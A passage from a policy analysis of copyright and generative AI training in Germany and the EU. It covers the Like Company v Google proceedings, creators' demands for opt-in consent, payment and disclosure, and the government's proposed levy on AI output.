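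The question has since reached the EU Court of Justice in *Like Company v Google*. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), Like Company, which runs Hungarian news portals, sued over answers from Google's chatbot Gemini, including a summary of an article about relocating dolphins. It claims that Google trained Gemini on its articles and reproduced them in answers. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice whether such training falls under the reproduction right and, if so, whether the text and data mining exception permits it. Two further questions concern the chatbot's answers. The European Copyright Society, a group of independent scholars, urged the Court to be cautious because the facts were unclear.

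On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, delivered his opinion (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He considers the training questions inadmissible because nothing indicates that Google used Like Company's articles for training, and because the press publishers' right covers only online uses, but he answered them anyway. He accepts that training involves reproduction, as Dornis and Stober argue, but concludes that the general exception usually allows it and that the three-step test does not require a narrower reading. Developers still may not take works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EuGH-Gutachten*.

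This opinion is the most serious setback for the study so far, but an Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, and the judges only began their deliberations that day. Szpunar also warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. If the Court follows his main advice, it will not answer the training questions, and national courts could go on disagreeing. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticised the opinion's economic assumptions, counting 34 premises about markets, 18 of them without a source, and pointing out that no competition authority has found that publishers can bargain with AI companies. After years of failed negotiations over authors' pay, ver.di has reason to doubt that freelancers can either.

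Szpunar was more favourable to Like Company on the chatbot's answers. Gemini can retrieve articles from the web while it composes an answer. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on his opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), such an answer can infringe the publisher's right if it reuses an article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Retelling the facts is allowed. The provider is liable if such copying is part of its business model or if it has not taken credible measures to prevent it. This would help publishers against news chatbots, but it would not give the journalists who wrote the articles any control over training.

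### Training outside Germany

Even if all these points were accepted, German copyright law would not cover all training, because it governs copying in Germany and many large models come from the United States. According to Dornis and Stober, the prevailing view is that German law does not apply to training abroad. They argue that if a model contains protected works, a company that offers it to users in Germany makes those works available there, so German law still applies and German courts have jurisdiction.

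The proposal applies only to memorised works, since a company cannot make a work available if its model does not contain it. It would help the songwriters in the OpenAI case much more than the author of the obscure poem. The study finds no exception for training in Germany before 7 June 2021, when the new exceptions took effect. That claim does not depend on the dispute over text and data mining, but it is also of limited use against companies that trained their models elsewhere.

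GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs, brought the question of training abroad before the Munich court in 2026. Suno had told a US court that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, as Stober and Dornis report, and argued that such copying was lawful as fair use under American law. It is therefore crucial for GEMA which country's law governs the copying, because Suno cannot rely on fair use under German law.

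The AI Act may offer another route. At the Berlin conference, the law professor Anna Bernzen argued that Article 53 requires every provider on the European market to respect EU copyright law, wherever it trains its models. The participants doubted that creators could sue under the article, since it only obliges providers to have a policy, but Dornis and Stober think private claims may be possible in some circumstances.

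## Consent, payment and disclosure: what is demanded and what is on offer

If the Court of Justice follows its Advocate General, the alliance will have to get most of what it wants from legislators. It has prepared for this since June 2025, when the Initiative Urheberrecht published its "three-pillar model", a programme of new rules, supervision and enforcement in court. In October 2025 the Initiative condensed the programme into 17 demands. The most recent version, *Leitplanken für generative KI* (2026), is a February statement to the Bundestag's culture committee. ver.di set out its own demands earlier, in the September 2023 leaflet *Gute Arbeit in der Kultur stärken*.

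### Consent

The alliance's central demand in February 2026 was "opt-in instead of opt-out". Under this rule, nobody could train a generative model on a protected work, or exploit the work through a model, without the rights holder's consent. Only genuine scientific research would remain exempt, and only if no company could use the results commercially. The alliance suggests a new exclusive right for AI training. It compares this to the right to make works available online, which Germany added to its Copyright Act in 2003. Lawyers had agreed that making works available online was a relevant use, but not on which existing right covered it.

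The alliance's position has hardened. In June 2025 it treated effective opt-outs as the basis for winning payment, as long as most lawyers believed that copyright exceptions covered AI training. In October it said that training required consent, but still asked for opt-outs that work. By February 2026 it considered the opt-out a failure.

The alliance argues that an opt-out works only if every creator can declare it, programs can read it, everyone who collects data respects it, somebody can check, and violations have consequences. It believes none of these conditions is met. Two years of European talks have produced no binding list of accepted opt-out methods, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs of the programs that collect data. A late opt-out does not help, because developers cannot remove a work from a model they have already trained. These points are convincing. The alliance also says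 that data collectors ignore robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a website that programs should leave alone, but its evidence for this is weaker because it cites only a blog post.

The alliance also argues that most rights holders would opt out if they could, so the law sets the wrong default. That is plausible for novelists and photographers, though the alliance cites no survey. It is much less plausible for the web as a whole, because copyright also protects many forum posts, product reviews and abandoned blogs, whose authors are hard to find and may not care. Under an opt-in, developers would have to leave all of this out, because silence would count as refusal. Collecting societies could license their own members' works but not those of the millions of people who never joined one.

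An opt-in would also do little about existing models, so it would burden new developers more than the companies that have already trained on everything they could find. The alliance expects licensing to help European AI firms by giving them legal certainty. That may be true for a firm that needs one archive of news articles, but a firm that wants to build a general model would face costs that its American competitors avoided.

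ver.di also demands an opt-in, and in 2023 it already described the opt-out as existing only on paper. But the union wants *authors* to release their works, while the alliance wrote in February that *rights holders* must agree. The difference matters to anyone who has signed a total buy-out contract. If a publisher has acquired the right to license AI training, it can opt in without asking the author.

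The alliance asks the Bundestag to act without waiting for the EU. This is legally risky because the 2019 directive requires member states to provide the general exception for text and data mining. Germany could require consent for training only if training does not count as text and data mining, and the Advocate General thinks it usually does. Changing the directive would be safer. The alliance claims that numerous member states believe training goes beyond the exception, but the Council summary it quotes, from December 2024, attributes this view only to "several".

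### Payment

Payment, the alliance told the Bundestag, is "not a substitute for missing consent but part of an orderly market". It wants a mixture of schemes because different kinds of work sell in different ways:

| Scheme | How it works | Can the creator refuse? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | The rights holder and the AI company sign a contract | Yes | Companies mostly want large catalogues |
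| Collective licence | A collecting society licenses its members' works together | Yes, by keeping the rights out of the society | Companies have to want the licence |
| Extended collective licence | The society's licence also covers non-members who do not withdraw | Yes, by withdrawing | Many non-members will not know about it |
| Statutory claim | The law allows the use and obliges the company to pay | Only if the law provides for it | The creator loses bargaining power |

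Individual licences mainly benefit the owners of large catalogues. Schwarzkopp (2026) notes in *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten* that Warner Music and Universal Music have made agreements with AI music companies. The alliance accuses specialised publishers of licensing texts to AI companies without consulting their authors or sharing the income with them. It cites only the companies' own announcements of such deals, so its claim about how authors were treated rests largely on its own word.

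Collective licences had few buyers in June 2025. GEMA had presented a licence for AI companies, and VG Wort offered one for use inside businesses through an American partner. VG Bild-Kunst had no AI tariff of its own, and nobody had shown interest in the business licence it offered jointly with VG Wort. The alliance admitted that the licences had not yet succeeded commercially. Companies that believe they may train for free have little reason to buy a licence. Spain has proposed an extended collective licence for AI training, but its collecting society would also need companies to negotiate with.

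Under a statutory claim, the company owes the money whether or not it wants to negotiate. In its leaflet, ver.di suggests paying for works used in training this way, on the model of the levy on copying devices. In BFS's *Stellungnahme Urheber im Bereich Film zur DIW Econ-Studie im Auftrag des BMJV* (2026), film editors and other groups call for a similar direct claim alongside licences. They cite the Copyright Act's special rules for film, under which producers usually acquire the rights. Without a direct claim, a producer could license a film for training and the editor might receive nothing.

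Creators who gain a statutory claim to payment can lose the right to refuse the use of their work. An illustrator who can forbid the use of a picture can ask for any sum, and a company that wants the picture has to pay it or do without. If the law allows the use, the company has no reason to offer more than the official rate, and the illustrator cannot withdraw the picture even if the rate is tiny. Some of the alliance's members fear that AI companies would gain legal certainty while creators received too little to make up for the damage. According to the alliance, many creators reject this "allowed but paid" rule.

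It also considers the comparison with the device levy misleading, because that levy pays for copies that individuals make for private use, whereas AI companies train models commercially to offer cheap alternatives to human work. ver.di avoids part of this objection by using the levy to collect the money but combining it with an opt-in, which prevents the loss of control that had led ver.di to reject the culture flat rate.

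The alliance's compromise in June 2025 was a statutory scheme from which rights holders could withdraw their works, either to license them directly, which the alliance calls a "licence override", or to keep them out of AI altogether. This protects the right to refuse but could weaken the scheme. If record companies and large publishers withdraw the most valuable works, collecting societies will have less to offer when they negotiate a rate for everyone else.

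All these schemes can apply to training or to output. A payment for training depends on the copying of works, so someone has to establish which works a company copied and which country's law applied. A payment for output is due when a model generates something for a user. In February the alliance asked for both. For output it proposed a new exclusive right, with an exception allowing use in return for payment. Creators would formally own the right but could use it only to collect money, not to stop the output. The alliance also wants payment for past training and warns that time limits for such claims are running out.

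The output proposal refers to a lecture by Robert Staats, a member of VG Wort's executive board, who said he was giving a personal opinion. Collecting societies would administer the new income and deduct their costs from it, and the alliance's leadership overlaps with GEMA's supervisory board. Nobody else could distribute small sums to tens of thousands of people, so the societies' interest in the proposal does not make it wrong. But they gain from a statutory scheme even at a low rate, whereas a creator might prefer to refuse consent.

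Publishers have a different interest, since they can sell archives directly and have less need of a collective scheme. They can also face their own writers in court. The alliance's June paper lists, in its survey of AI disputes, lawsuits by journalists against the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, involving both the DJV and ver.di.

### Disclosure and enforcement

The third demand is that AI companies disclose the "origin, nature and extent" of their training data, as the alliance put it in October 2025. It added that trade secrets must not be a pretext for hiding infringements. ver.di would require foundation model makers to disclose their data whenever it includes protected works or personal data, and wants creators to be able to trace how their works are used. Such disclosure would go well beyond the public summary under the AI Act.

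By February 2026 the alliance had worked out a system in three stages:

1. Companies publish standardised reports that others can audit.
2. In a dispute, a court orders fuller disclosure to the affected creators, experts and authorities under rules of confidentiality.
3. A company that refuses pays a fine or suffers a disadvantage when the court weighs the evidence.

The second stage is a sensible answer to the trade-secrets objection, because competitors would not see the data. But it requires records, and the alliance wants companies to log what their programs collected, where the data came from and which model used them. The alliance dismisses the worry that this would slow innovation, arguing that AI products cannot work in the long run without clean records. Yet in the same statement it accuses companies of training on illegal sources on a massive scale, and their products clearly work.

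Disclosure would matter most in court, where creators usually cannot prove that a company used their works. In October the alliance wanted companies to prove that they had used no protected works. This would be almost impossible for a company with a large model, since nearly everything on the web may be protected. The February version, which follows a French Senate bill of December 2025, is more reasonable. A court would presume that a company had used a work if there was some indication of it, and the company could rebut the presumption.

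An indication might be an expert analysis, a record of a program collecting data from a website, or output that closely resembles the original. An illustrator with a personal website could look for such visits in the server's records. But if a picture appeared only on other people's sites and no model reproduces it, the presumption might never take effect, so creators would still need the company's own list.

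The alliance wants the AI Office, the European Commission's body for supervising general-purpose models, to check compliance with disclosure duties and opt-outs, handle complaints and punish violations. The German Patent and Trade Mark Office could take on copyright questions at national level. The February statement also calls for an advisory board of rights holders. Since few freelancers can afford to sue a large AI company, the alliance also asks for lawsuits brought by associations and for funds to pay for them.

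The alliance rejects a compulsory central EU register of works and reservations, preferring a network of voluntary registers that can exchange data. It gives no reason in its short list, but a compulsory register would be hard to reconcile with the principle that copyright arises without registration, and would put people who did not know about it at a disadvantage. With a network, however, a developer would have to consult many registers and could more easily claim to have missed a reservation. The alliance therefore wants the EU to recognise certain technical standards for reservations and oblige companies to respect them.

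The European Parliament has taken a similar position. Its legal affairs committee adopted a report by Axel Voss on 28 January 2026. As the alliance understood the text before its official publication, the report calls for companies to disclose which protected works they used to train generative AI, in effect an itemised list, and supports respect for opt-outs and a working licence market. The alliance welcomed these points but criticised others. Parliament's resolution followed on 10 March, according to medianet's *Konferenz zu Urheberrecht und KI in Wien* (2026). Such a resolution puts political pressure on the Commission but imposes no duties on AI companies.

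### What copyright cannot do at work

ver.di's leaflet also deals with a problem that neither consent nor disclosure would solve. Clients increasingly ask translators to correct machine translations, and digital artists to put the finishing touches to generated images. ver.di fears that such work is monotonous and that clients will pay less for it than for original work. This could happen even if the AI company had licensed every text and picture it trained on.

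ver.di demands that clients not dictate which technical tools creators use. It wants works agreements and collective agreements to regulate AI, and employers to tell both employees and freelancers where they use it and why. It also says that a company planning to hand tasks to an AI system should involve the affected staff from the beginning and offer voluntary training.

A freelance illustrator who delivers a finished picture can reasonably demand free choice of tools. The demand is harder to defend for an employee, because employers normally decide which equipment their staff use. Collective agreements are more promising for employees, since ver.di can negotiate them without waiting for a new law, but they do not protect a freelancer whose client stops commissioning work.

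### The German government's proposal

The government has moved closer to the alliance on payment, but not on consent. In November 2025, Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig told the alliance's conference that legislators would have to discuss changes if the licence market did not pick up noticeably. She returned with a proposal on 9 November 2026, by which time the conference had become a kind of "party congress of copyright", according to the photographers' association FREELENS (*KI Newsletter #31*, 2026).

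Hubig wants providers to pay when their systems generate content, "regardless of whether works are recognisable in the output". *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the fullest account. Hubig argued that EU law applies to content generated in the EU, wherever a company trained its model. A rule covering only training would not go far enough, because the Munich court had applied American law to Suno's training in the United States. The output rule would also spare creators from proving that a model contains their works.

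The government included the idea in its reply to a Commission consultation on copyright. It has not published the reply, but the news agency dpa reported the contents on 27 November. Providers of generative AI would pay for output that competes with human works, and collecting societies would distribute the money. Only rights holders who make their works available for training free of charge would receive a share. Those who object could negotiate their own licences. Companies offering models in the EU would have to prove that they comply with EU copyright law. Rights holders would find it easier to object and to check whether companies had respected their objection.

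These last points meet part of the alliance's demands on disclosure. But the government's plan keeps the opt-out, and creators who do not object would apparently be treated as having given permission. The plan resembles ver.di's 2023 proposal in that people whose works are available for training would receive money through collecting societies. Under ver.di's proposal, however, creators would first have to actively release their works.

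The scheme would pay nothing to people who object, which is hard to reconcile with the reason for the payment. If providers owe money because their output competes with human work, it competes just as much with the work of an illustrator who objected. That illustrator would get nothing even if an older model had already learned from the pictures. Excluding people who object does make sense if the money is a price for permission, and it prevents a record company from collecting both a licence fee and a share. But people who will never be offered a licence by an AI company would have to give up the only payment available to them in order to use their legal right to refuse.

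The press reports mention no rate, so the amount of money involved is unknown. If collecting societies paid each of the roughly 140,000 people the alliance speaks for 2,100 euros a year, about a tenth of the average income in the artists' insurance fund, they would have to distribute about 294 million euros a year, before any share for publishers or for creators abroad.

It is also unclear which AI output competes with human work. A generated song clearly does, but Cornelißen asks whether program code or a list of software tests would count. Cornelißen also expects providers to pass the cost on to customers, and the government warns that new rules could make foundation models more expensive or less available in Europe.

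Other governments support new legislation. At a culture ministers' meeting in Brussels on 20 November, Germany and 14 other member states, including France, Poland and Spain, urged the Commission to present a proposal soon, according to *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hesse, 2026). Their appeal does not yet mean they support the German payment model. The Commission plans a package for the second quarter of 2027 that also concerns copyright. Parliament and the member states will then have to negotiate.

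### One illustrator under four systems

Suppose an illustrator has drawn a children's book. Some of the pictures are on her website, and others are on the sites of her publisher and several bookshops. No AI company has contacted her.

| System | What she has to do | Can she keep her pictures out of training? | What she earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out, as today | Reserve her rights wherever the pictures appear | Only if every site carries the reservation and companies respect it | Nothing, unless a company buys a licence |
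| Opt-in | Nothing | Yes, unless her contract lets the publisher decide | Nothing, unless a company buys a licence |
| Levy without consent | Register with VG Bild-Kunst | No | A share of the levy |
| Government's plan | Decide whether to object | Yes, if the improved opt-out works | A share if she does not object; otherwise only what she can negotiate |

The opt-in gives her the most control but probably no income, since a company that needs millions of pictures can do without hers. The levy pays her something, but she has no control. If she wants both control and income, ver.di's combination of opt-in and levy suits her best, provided enough other creators release their works for companies to want the package. Under the government's plan she has to choose between the two, and either way she will still compete with generated pictures for her next commission.
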